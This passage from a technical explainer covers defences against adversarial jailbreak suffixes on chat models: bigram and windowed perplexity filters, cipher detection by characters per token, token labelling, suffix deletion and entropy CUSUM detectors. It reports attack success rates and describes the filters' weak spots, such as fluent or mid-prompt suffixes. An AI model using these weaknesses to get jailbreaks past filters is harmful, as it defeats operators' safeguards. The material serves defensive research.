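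The score also depends on the constant chosen for smoothing. If the formula added 100 to each pair count instead of 1, an unseen pair after the same common token would score 16.1 nats instead of 20.7. The window above, with its three unseen pairs, would then total 64.4 nats and pass at the old threshold. Adding 0.01 would raise an unseen pair's score to 25.3 nats. Anyone who changes the constant has to recompute the threshold on natural text.

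### Choosing the window, the statistic and the length of the n-gram

Boreiko and colleagues tried different window sizes, other statistics in place of perplexity, and n-grams of two to six tokens. They chose bigram perplexity over a window of 8 tokens because it best separated natural text from GCG suffixes.

As with a neural filter, a single odd token can determine the score of a very short window, while a long window needs more evidence of an attack. With the values used above, about 39% of the pairs in a window of any length must be unseen to reach the threshold. An 8-token window therefore needs 3 unseen pairs out of 7, and a 20-token window needs 8 out of 19.

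Perplexity also uses more of the information in the table than simpler statistics would. A count of unseen pairs, for example, would give an unseen pair the same weight whether its first token occurs a billion times or ten times. It would also ignore pairs that have been seen but are extremely rare. Using only the least probable pair would let a single typing error determine the score.

The result for longer n-grams is more surprising. A model that uses more context should predict ordinary text better, as it did in Jurafsky and Martin's Wall Street Journal experiment. Yet in this filter, longer n-grams separated attacks from natural text less well than pairs did. The reason is that the counts become sparse. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a trillion tokens of text cover the possible combinations as follows:

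| Tokens in the n-gram | Possible n-grams | Corpus tokens per possible n-gram |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 billion | about 980 |
| 3 | 33 trillion | 0.03 |
| 4 | $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ | about 1 in a million |
| 5 | $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 6 | $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The corpus is large enough that a token pair's absence from it is evidence that the pair is unusual. This doesn't work for sequences of four or more tokens, because nearly every possible combination is absent, including most of the sensible ones.

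Add-one smoothing makes the problem worse for both natural text and suffixes. For example, the first five tokens of a harmless phrase might occur together 50 times in the corpus, followed by the same sixth token 40 times. Without smoothing, that sixth token has a probability of 0.8 and a surprisal of 0.22 nats. With smoothing, its probability falls to 41/32,050 and its surprisal rises to 6.66 nats, because the 32,000 added counts far outnumber the 50 real ones.

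The suffix starts to look less surprising. The corpus almost certainly doesn't contain the same five jumbled tokens in the same order, so any next token gets a probability of 1/32,000, which is a surprisal of 10.37 nats. An unseen pair in the bigram table could have twice that surprisal. The scores of natural text rise and those of suffixes fall until they are close together.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that more context is useless for detecting suffixes. Smoothing methods that fall back on shorter n-grams when longer ones are missing would probably lose much less. But their formulas are more complicated, so it would be harder to see why a particular window got its score.

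A more serious limitation is that Boreiko and colleagues selected the settings, and with them the threshold, on only 95 GCG suffixes. Each suffix accounts for more than one percentage point of the detection rate, so small differences between settings could come from only two or three suffixes. Even if a filter caught all 95, its true miss rate on similar suffixes could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate of how much natural text the filter accepts doesn't depend on these suffixes.

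### Effect on attacks made without regard to the filter

Boreiko and colleagues then measured how well existing attacks worked on ten models with and without the filter. Besides GCG, they tested random search, which needs no gradients. It changes suffix tokens at random and keeps the changes that make a compliant answer more probable. Neither attack was adapted to the filter. The table gives average attack success rates, where 1 means a harmful answer to every request.

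| Attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| GCG | 0.28 | about 0.01 |

The paper gives an average of 0.09 for GCG with the filter, but its results for the individual models average about 0.01. The lower figure is correct unless the individual results are also wrong. Under either figure, the filter stopped most of the GCG attacks that succeeded without it.

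The result for random search is more impressive than the one for GCG. Random search was by far the stronger attack, drawing harmful answers to nearly nine requests in ten, and the filter reduced that to zero. It is also a better test of the filter's settings, because Boreiko and colleagues chose them using GCG suffixes, so a similar fall for GCG is roughly what one would expect. GCG also left less room for improvement, since it failed on about 72% of requests even without a filter.

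Boreiko and colleagues went on to adapt popular attacks to the filter, which is a much harder test.

### What the counts reveal about a suffix

A neural model gives each token a surprisal but no explanation for it. With a table of counts, an analyst can look up why a window scored as it did. Here is an invented example of a flagged window, again with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

| Pair | Occurrences of the first token | Occurrences of the pair | Surprisal |
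|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 18 million | 4.02 |
| 2 | 1 billion | 0 | 20.72 |
| 3 | 5 million | 0 | 15.43 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 40 | 8.64 |
| 5 | 30 million | 0 | 17.22 |
| 6 | 800 million | 900 | 13.70 |
| 7 | 2 billion | 40 million | 3.91 |

The total is 83.64 nats, above 73.9, and the perplexity is about 155,000. Three unseen pairs contribute 53.4 nats, nearly two thirds of the total. Pair 6 contributes 13.7 nats even though it occurs 900 times in the corpus. Pairs 1 and 7 are ordinary, perhaps because the window overlaps some readable text at one end.

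If the program also keeps separate counts for each part of the corpus, the analyst can see where the rare pairs come from. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks use both pairs that never occur in real text and rare pairs that occur mainly in particular sources, such as Reddit or code. If all 900 occurrences of pair 6 were in program files, for instance, the pair would be unremarkable in a programming question but odd in a question about medieval history.

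The source of a pair is weak evidence by itself, because harmless prompts often contain code and internet slang. It is more useful for correcting false alarms. If many false alarms contain pairs from one programming language, an operator can add more of that language to the corpus and recount. With a neural scorer, the operator would have to train the model further or replace it, and either could change the score of every other prompt.

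Boreiko and colleagues also prefer bigram counts because perplexities from different neural models are not comparable. Their filter uses its own tokeniser and table of counts, so a text gets the same score whichever chat model will answer it. A company that runs several chat models therefore has to set the threshold only once.

A bigram table with room for every pair in a 32,000-token vocabulary has about a billion cells, which take up roughly 8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. An ordinary server can hold that in memory and needs no graphics processor. With a 200,000-token vocabulary, the table would take up 320 gigabytes, so the program would have to store only the pairs that occur.

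Bigram counts ignore context beyond each pair, so nonsense made of common pairs gets through. The table covers only text up to the date of its corpus, so it may lack the pairs in a new product name until someone recounts with newer text. The filter also rejects far more text in languages that the corpus barely covers.

### Cheaper measures based on characters

Some detectors use characters instead of pairs of tokens. One version applies the n-gram method to estimate how likely each character is from the characters just before it. With 100 different characters, a table of pairs has only 10,000 entries.

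Docs.rs' *Module perplexity*, the documentation of a module for the Rust programming language, describes a detector of this type for suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN, another automated attack. The detector treats very high perplexity as a sign of gibberish and very low perplexity as a sign of repeated characters or patterns. It also checks for low token entropy, which here means that a text repeats the same few tokens, and is different from low next-token entropy. The documentation gives no detection rates.

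Character bigrams probably don't work as well as token bigrams on GCG suffixes. Most tokens in such a suffix are ordinary words or pieces of words, so the letters within each one follow one another normally. Only the joins between tokens can look odd, and a join is often a letter, a space and another letter, which is common in English. Character bigrams should work better on random strings of letters, where nearly every character is unexpected.

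An even simpler measure is the average number of characters per token. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses it to detect requests that an attacker has disguised with a cipher or an encoding. Chat models can often read such text, but the safety filters in front of them may not recognise it.

The measure works because most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common strings, including whole words, therefore end up as single long tokens. Ciphered text contains few common strings, so the tokeniser splits it into short pieces. For example, GPT-4o's tokeniser encodes one 613-character passage of plain English in 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

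Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways: the alphabet cipher, reversed text, Base64 (an encoding of data as letters and digits), binary code and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits. They then found the best threshold for each of four tokenisers. A prompt counts as disguised if its average falls below the threshold.

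| Tokeniser | Threshold, characters per token | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each of the other four disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

For each tokeniser, the accuracy is identical on four different disguises. This suggests that the errors are mostly the same ordinary prompts with unusually short tokens. If so, because each comparison has equal numbers of disguised and ordinary prompts, the overall error rate of 0.4% for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o would mean a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. The rate would be about 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. These are good results for such a crude measure, but the rates are several times the 0.1% of natural text that the bigram filter rejects by design. Zychlinski and Kainan also report accuracy on the same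 prompts they used to set the thresholds.

Prompts that contain code are likely to cause more false alarms. *LoPace* (2026), a study of prompt compression, measured 386 prompts with one of OpenAI's tokenisers and found that those with a lot of code usually had 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token. The lower end is below the 2.92 threshold for GPT-4o, but the comparison is rough because GPT-4o uses a newer tokeniser. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text and found that characters per token varied significantly with both the tokeniser and the kind of text. Each tokeniser therefore needs its own threshold, and one that works for English prose could do badly on numbers, identifiers or emoji.

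Other scripts are a bigger problem. The measure became much worse at telling disguised prompts from ordinary ones when Zychlinski and Kainan included Chinese and Arabic, where a token usually covers few characters. They propose a second check with GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits one Chinese character into several meaningless pieces. If a program converts each piece back to text separately and adds up the lengths, the total is greater than the length of the original, whereas for English the two are equal. The program can use this difference to recognise a prompt in another script and exempt it from the threshold, but then it has no check for disguised text in that script.

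Zychlinski and Kainan also scored their prompts with three small neural models and found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate the disguised prompts from the ordinary ones. This is probably partly because some disguises are highly repetitive. For example, binary code contains only ones, zeros and spaces, so a model can predict much of it after a few characters. The number of characters per token stays low even when the text is predictable.

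For a prompt that is only partly disguised, they suggest a sliding window and show an example with 5-token windows, but they report no error rates for it. A 5-token window of ordinary text can easily contain a number, some punctuation and two short words, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher than for whole prompts.

They did not test the method on GCG suffixes, where it has a basic weakness because it ignores token order. The jumbled string "the of went my is have were go" has 30 characters and, if each word is one token, 8 tokens. That is 3.75 characters per token, comfortably above all four thresholds, and rearranging the words into a sentence would hardly change the figure. A suffix full of punctuation and short fragments might fall below a threshold, but one made mostly of whole words would not. The bigram filter is sensitive to order because it counts ordered pairs of adjacent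 tokens.

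## Marking which tokens belong to the suffix

The perplexity and bigram filters classify a prompt as a whole. A windowed filter also shows which window scored highest, but that window can begin in the middle of the request or cover only part of the suffix. A token labeller marks each token as ordinary or suffix, which shows where the suffix starts and ends.

Labels let a service delete the suffix instead of blocking the whole prompt. The chat model then receives the plain request and can refuse it. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) built such a filter in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*. Labels also help people investigate an attack. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) locate instructions that an attacker has hidden in material such as product reviews. They point out that the location can reveal which reviewer was responsible, and that an operator can recover the clean text and use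 it for the original task.

### Why a threshold on single tokens fails

The simplest method marks every token whose surprisal exceeds a threshold. It wrongly marks isolated surprising tokens in ordinary text, such as rare names and typos, and misses some predictable tokens in the suffix, such as the second half of a split word. A threshold low enough to catch those predictable tokens will also catch many rare names.

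Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested a threshold on each token's surprisal on LLaMA-2-7B, using the threshold with the best F1. In 24% of the attacks they flagged, at least one token of the request itself exceeded the threshold. The test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and 39% of the flagged prompts were harmless. Using a running sum of the surprisals, which combines evidence from neighbouring tokens, raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87.

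*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier defence against backdoors, which are trigger words that a tampered model has learned to react to. The defence deleted each word whose removal sharply lowered a sentence's GPT-2 perplexity. It also wrongly deleted an average of 0.63 words, mostly rare ones, from each clean sentence.

### A charge for each change of label

In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Zhengmian Hu and colleagues use each token's neighbours to help decide whether it belongs to the suffix. They first posted the paper in 2023 and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They assume that suffix tokens form an unbroken run, because longer adversarial strings are more effective, so a surprising token among ordinary ones is probably a rare word.

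The method compares two explanations for each token. If the token is ordinary, its probability is the one the language model gave it. If it belongs to a suffix, the method treats it as a random draw from the $N$ printable tokens in the vocabulary, each equally likely, so its probability is $1/N$. Real suffixes are not that random, but this assumption requires no examples of attacks.

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the token at position $t$ belongs to the suffix and 0 if it doesn't. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the method chooses the labels that minimise:

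$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(1-c_t)\,s_t + c_t \ln N\big] + \mu\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|c_{t+1}-c_t|$$

In the first sum, each ordinary token contributes its surprisal $s_t$ and each suffix token contributes $\ln N$, which is about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000. $\mu$ is an extra penalty for each marked token, so a positive value makes the method less likely to mark tokens. $\lambda$ is the penalty for each change of label between neighbouring tokens. If $\lambda$ is 0, the method marks every token with a surprisal above $\ln N + \mu$, and if $\lambda$ is very large, all tokens get the same label.

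Compared with leaving a token unmarked, marking it adds the following to the total:

$$a_t = \ln N + \mu - s_t$$

A negative $a_t$ lowers the total. Here is an invented eight-token prompt in which the third token is a rare name and the last four are a suffix. To keep the numbers simple, the example uses $\mu = 0$ and $N \approx 22{,}000$, so $\ln N \approx 10$.

| Position | Token | Surprisal | Cost of marking | Label with no charge | Label with $\lambda = 5$ |
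|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 5 | 5 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| 2 | Ordinary | 3 | 7 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| 3 | Rare name | 14 | −4 | Suffix | Ordinary |
| 4 | Ordinary | 2 | 8 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| 5 | Suffix | 13 | −3 | Suffix | Suffix |
| 6 | Suffix | 15 | −5 | Suffix | Suffix |
| 7 | Suffix | 7 | 3 | Ordinary | Suffix |
| 8 | Suffix | 16 | −6 | Suffix | Suffix |

Without the penalty, the method wrongly marks the name as part of the suffix and misses the seventh token. No other threshold would label all eight tokens correctly, because the name is more surprising than two of the suffix tokens.

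With a penalty of $\lambda = 5$ per label change, marking only the name saves 4 nats but adds a penalty of 10 for two changes. Marking the last four tokens saves 11 nats and adds a penalty of 5 for one change. Leaving out the seventh token would save another 3 nats but add two more changes. The best labelling is therefore the correct one, with the last four tokens marked. Any $\lambda$ between 2 and 11 gives the same result. Below 2 the method also marks the name, and above 11 it marks nothing.

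### Finding the best labels

A prompt of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ possible labellings, far too many to try. Hu and colleagues find the best one exactly with dynamic programming, which builds the solution one token at a time. At each position, the program stores only two numbers: the lowest total so far if the current token is unmarked, and the lowest total if it is marked. Each new pair depends only on the previous pair:

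$$\delta_t(c) = a_t c + \min_{c'}\big[\delta_{t-1}(c') + \lambda|c-c'|\big]$$

In the example, the totals are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total if unmarked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest total if marked | 5 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

The program then works backwards from the last token, which it marks because the marked total, −6, is lower than the unmarked total, 0. For each earlier token, it adds the penalty of 5 to the total for the label that differs from the one it chose for the token after it, then picks the label with the lower total. The fifth token stays marked because 2 is less than 0 + 5. The fourth becomes unmarked because 9 is more than 0 + 5, and all the tokens before it also have lower totals when unmarked.

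The computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length and is tiny compared with running the language model, which runs only once. Hu and colleagues use the smallest GPT-2, which needs less than 1 gigabyte of memory and no graphics processor.

The first token again needs its own rule, because the method often marked it by mistake. Hu and colleagues set its two probabilities equal, so they don't favor either label. The first token then normally takes the same label as the second.

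### How position affects the charge

The penalty for changing labels makes a run of tokens harder to mark in the middle of a prompt than at the end. A run at the end requires one change of label, so the method marks it only if doing so lowers the rest of the objective by more than $\lambda$. A run in the middle requires two changes, so the reduction must exceed $2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 20$, a setting Hu and colleagues use for their main results, a 20-token suffix must have an average surprisal more than 1 nat above the break-even point of $\ln N + \mu$, and the same string in the middle must average more than 2 nats above it. A lone token in the middle would need a surprisal of about 50 nats, which practically never happens.

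This suits a suffix, which comes last. It is a disadvantage if an attacker hides the string inside a long email or the program scores the suffix together with text the service adds after it.

The penalty for changing labels between neighboring tokens does not protect a harmless message that is improbable throughout, because marking the whole prompt requires no label change. It also gives limited protection to a long improbable passage within an otherwise normal prompt. Code, web addresses and mathematics, which *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists as likely causes of false alarms, often occur in unbroken runs, as suffixes do, so contiguity does little to distinguish them from an attack.

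The method's published versions use inconsistent signs, which matters for implementation. In the 2023 version's main formula, the penalty for changing labels has the wrong sign, so a positive $\lambda$ would reward changes. The sign is correct in that version's algorithm and in Hu and colleagues' 2025 poster. The sign of $\mu$ also differs, so the reported setting of $\mu = -1$ discourages marking tokens as part of the suffix under the 2023 formula but encourages it under the poster's.

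### A probability for each token

The optimisation gives no indication of how close a decision was. The second algorithm in the paper uses the same costs to give each token a probability of belonging to the suffix. It assigns every possible labelling a probability that falls as its total cost rises:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t c_t - \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|c_{t+1}-c_t|\right)$$

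The parameters $\lambda$ and $\mu$ now describe a prior, the probability of each labelling before the surprisals are taken into account. Under this prior, a larger $\lambda$ makes label changes less likely, and $\mu$ sets how likely suffix tokens are. The optimisation finds the labelling with the highest probability.

To get the probability for one token, the program has to add up the probabilities of all labellings that mark it. It again stores two numbers per position, but replaces the minimum with a sum:

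$$F_t(c) = a_t c - \ln\sum_{c'}\exp\big(-F_{t-1}(c') - \lambda|c-c'|\big)$$

Starting from the last token, a backward pass then turns these numbers into probabilities. At each step it computes how likely each label is given the next token's label, and averages over the next token's two possible labels. The cost is again proportional to the length of the prompt. For the eight tokens above, still with $\lambda = 5$, the results are:

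| Position | Surprisal | Probability of belonging to the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 3 | below 0.1% |
| 3 | 14 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 13 | 94.5% |
| 6 | 15 | 99.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 99.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 99.7% |

The seventh token has a 99% probability of belonging to the suffix despite its low surprisal, because its neighbours almost certainly belong to it. The fifth is less certain because the suffix might start one token later. Hu and colleagues suggest displaying these probabilities as a heat map over the text, which would let a reviewer quickly see doubtful boundaries.

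The same calculation gives the probability that no token belongs to a suffix, which serves as a score for the whole prompt. It is 0.2% in this example. In the paper, it is 99.996% for one ordinary sentence and about $10^{-27}$ for one request with a GCG suffix. Such extreme figures should not be taken literally, because the calculation treats suffix tokens as random draws and the language model's probabilities as correct for all ordinary text. An unusual but harmless passage could therefore also get a tiny probability.

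### Results on 107 suffixes

Hu and colleagues generated 107 suffixes with GCG and appended them to plain-language requests from Zou and colleagues' paper on that attack. For comparison, they used 107 requests from the same source without suffixes. Both algorithms classified all 214 prompts correctly.

They also measured how well the algorithms located the suffix tokens. Precision and recall here count tokens instead of prompts. Intersection over union (IoU) takes all tokens that are marked, in a suffix or both, and gives the share that are both. The 2023 version reports:

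| Algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 0.629 | 0.795 | 0.702 | 0.541 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.625 | 0.782 | 0.695 | 0.532 |

At these rates, the optimisation would correctly mark about 16 tokens of a 20-token suffix and wrongly mark about 9 ordinary tokens. A service that deleted the marked tokens would remove much of a one-sentence request and leave about 4 suffix tokens in the prompt.

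These token-level scores are weak even compared with those of a labeller that marks every token in an attack prompt. That labeller has a recall of 1, and with a 20-token suffix its F1 is above 0.702 whenever the request has fewer than 17 tokens. One request printed in the paper has only eleven words. The algorithms are more useful than this labeller because they leave plain requests unmarked, but their scores are poor evidence that they accurately find the boundary between request and suffix.

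In the 2023 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and four Llama 2 models as scoring models, and reported identical token-level scores for all eight to four decimal places. This agreement is not credible, because the two families have different tokenisers and give different probabilities. The figures may all come from one model.

In a later version, Hu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ separately for each scoring model. They tried 41 values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 2,000 and 21 values of $\mu$ between −5 and 5, and kept the pair with the best IoU. The chosen values of $\lambda$ ranged from 6.32 to 20. They report that larger models identify adversarial text better, but that the smallest GPT-2 still classifies every prompt correctly. They don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose the settings, so the tuned token-level scores are probably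 somewhat too high.

The perfect prompt-level result is more convincing, but the test was small and easy. With no errors on 107 ordinary prompts, the false-alarm rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to missed attacks. The ordinary prompts were all plain English requests, and all the suffixes came from GCG. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on suffixes being contiguous and having high perplexity, and that it may need changes if attackers generate them differently.

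### Deleting the marked text

Khachaturov and Mullins built a filter that labels larger units and learns from examples of attacks. One model splits the prompt into roughly sentence-length segments, and a second, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, classifies each segment as ordinary or suffix. They trained it on ordinary instructions combined with suffixes from a collection of 419,429 generated by GCG and AmpleGCG, a model trained to write similar suffixes.

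Their filter also assumes that a suffix is contiguous, but it applies a simpler rule. If it flags a single segment between two unflagged ones, it removes the flag, because a real suffix rarely has ordinary text on both sides. It then deletes the segments that are still flagged.

Khachaturov and Mullins tested the filter on harmful requests with new suffixes from AmpleGCG and its successor. They counted an attack as successful if any of 20 suffixes for a request got a harmful answer.

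| Target model | Suffix generator | Attack success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG-plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The filter completely removed 76.4% of the suffixes, and in 2.9% of cases it deleted the entire prompt. In one failure on GPT-3.5, the filter left only two ordinary-looking words of the suffix, and the model still complied. A labeller that misses a fifth of the suffix tokens could therefore leave a working attack, although the remaining fragment would often be harmless.

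Deleting the suffix also relies on the chat model to refuse the request that remains. Khachaturov and Mullins left Vicuna out of the test because it gave harmful answers to 53.5% of the requests even without a suffix. For a model like that, a service would do better to block the whole prompt.

False alarms are also harder for users to notice when the filter removes a sentence instead of blocking the whole prompt, because the only sign may be a worse answer. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a sentence refers to, the filter reduced accuracy by 3.9% for Mistral-7B and 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On mathematics problems, accuracy changed by no more than 1% for all three models tested.

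A trained model can also label individual tokens. *GuardNet* (2025) creates its training labels by comparing each ordinary prompt with an attacked version and marking every token that differs. This gives exact labels without manual work, but only for attacks that the developers can already generate. Hu and colleagues' method uses attack examples only to choose $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and needs only a few.

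## Finding where the suffix starts from a sustained change in entropy

Labelling tokens by surprisal depends on improbable tokens, and a fluent suffix may contain few of them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector for such suffixes that uses next-token entropy instead. It adds up small rises in entropy over many tokens, raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, and estimates where the rise began.

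Alshaalan and Rodrigues started from the observation that, in the models they tested, harmless and harmful requests without a suffix have entropies similar to those of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every user message. Optimised suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high, even when the perplexity of the whole prompt looks normal. The researchers suggest that high entropy helps an attacker because the search for a suffix has more plausible tokens to choose from and can keep the text fluent.

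### A baseline from the system prompt

The detector needs to know what entropy is normal for a given model and service. The system prompt is the same for every request, so the program can measure the entropy at each of its $m$ tokens and use these values as a baseline:

$$\hat\mu = \mathrm{median}(H_1,\dots,H_m), \qquad \hat\sigma = 1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,|H_i - \hat\mu|$$

The second median is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an entropy from the middle value. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. The program also sets a small minimum for $\hat\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero later.

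Suppose a system prompt has five tokens with entropies of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 nats. The median is 2.0, and the distances from it are 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.6. The median distance is 0.5, which gives a scale $\hat\sigma$ of 0.741. If the last entropy were 6.0 instead of 2.6, the mean would rise from 1.96 to 2.64, but neither median would change. A few positions where the model is very uncertain therefore have little effect on the baseline.

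The program then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's message as a distance from this baseline:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

This step needs no examples of attacks, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues call the detector training-free, although they use labelled attacks and ordinary prompts to choose the alarm threshold. They tested each model with only its standard system prompt, so their results don't show how well the baseline works with the longer and more varied prompts that developers write.

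### Adding up the deviations

The detector combines the deviations with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. The sum starts at 0 and changes with each token:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

The detector subtracts the constant $k$, called the slack, from the sum at every token. The sum can never fall below 0, so a long stretch of low entropy doesn't hide a later rise. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where the sum reaches the threshold $h$. It takes the token after the sum was last 0 as the start of the suffix, or the first token of the prompt if the sum was never 0.

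Here is an example with the baseline above, a slack of 0 and a threshold of 5:

| Token | Entropy | Deviation $Z_t$ | Sum $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.02 | 3.64 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 1.21 | 4.86 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 2.16 | 7.01 |

The small rise at token 2 disappears at token 3. From token 4 on, every entropy is above the baseline, and the alarm comes at token 7. The last reset was at token 3, so the estimated start is token 4. No single deviation exceeds 2.16, so the alarm depends on several moderate deviations in a row.

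The estimate lags the suffix's actual start because a token changes the entropy only at later positions. If a suffix caused the rise at token 4, it began at token 3 or earlier.

Real thresholds are much higher than 5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B at a slack of 0. If the sum is at 0 when a 20-token suffix begins, the deviations must average about 2.2 for the sum to reach that threshold by the end of the prompt. If they average 1, the suffix must be at least 44 tokens long. Their plots show the sum rising abruptly after GCG suffixes begin and gradually after fluent ones do, so a short fluent suffix could end before the sum reaches the threshold.

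### What the theory of CUSUM requires

CUSUM is known for strong optimality results, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review. In the basic setting, the observations are independent and follow one known distribution, $f_0$, before the change and another, $f_1$, after it. For each observation $x$, CUSUM adds the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

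This quantity is negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the sum stays near 0 and then climbs. Comparing only the latest observation with a threshold, as a single-token perplexity filter does, discards the evidence from earlier observations. Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average detection delay for a given rate of false alarms.

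The slack also comes from this ratio. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises from 0 to $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio is $\delta(x - \delta/2)$. Dividing by $\delta$ leaves $x - \delta/2$, which is what the recursion above adds when the slack is half the expected shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the same rule and calls 0.5 a common default, suited to a shift of one standard deviation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used a slack of 0 for their main results.

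They do not claim that their detector is optimal, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens depend strongly on each other. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, analyse sums of quantities other than log-likelihood ratios, but they assume that the average amount added is negative before the change. Subtracting the median and using a slack of 0 doesn't ensure this. Entropy cannot fall below 0 but can rise far above its median, so its mean is probably above the median, as in the system prompt with the 6.0. If so, the sum would tend to drift upwards even in ordinary text.

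Even if the deviations averaged exactly 0, long prompts would still cause false alarms. If the deviations were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest sum would average roughly 12 over 100 tokens, 24 over 400 and 39 over 1,000. A threshold of 43.9 would be safe for a short question but not for a pasted report. The sums would be even higher if deviations tended to stay high or low for several tokens, as they probably do in real text.

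The classical theory also minimises the delay before an alarm, because a factory or power network keeps running while the fault continues. This delay matters little for a prompt filter, which can read the whole message before the model answers, so an alarm at the last token is as useful as one at the tenth. Xie and colleagues distinguish this online problem from offline detection, which locates a change in a complete sequence. An offline method could use the tokens on both sides of each possible start, and might locate a suffix more accurately.

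### Detection on perplexity-matched prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on the same models, attacks and ordinary prompts as windowed perplexity. The 1,012 attacks for each model came from five families:

| Family | Attacks | How the method produces a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 200 | Replaces tokens with guidance from gradients |
| AutoDAN | 200 | Writes from left to right, aiming for both compliance and readability |
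| AdvPrompter | 312 | Trains a smaller language model to write suffixes |
| BEAST | 100 | Uses beam search, which extends several promising strings at once |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 200 | Recombines successful prompts with a genetic algorithm |

The two methods called AutoDAN come from different research groups. Some of the GCG suffixes were also optimised to get past LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe.

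Half of the 1,012 ordinary prompts came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of varied instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched their perplexity to that of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity scored near chance because of this matching, so the score does not show how well it would perform on ordinary traffic.

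They divided the prompts into five parts, chose each threshold on four of them to maximise F1, and measured the result on the fifth. The table compares the entropy sum with the windowed perplexity filter that had the best F1 for each model:

| Model | Best window, F1 | Entropy sum, F1 | Best window, AUROC | Entropy sum, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
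| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Because half the prompts in this test are attacks, a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67. A useful filter has to score higher than that, so an F1 of 0.77 is a modest result.

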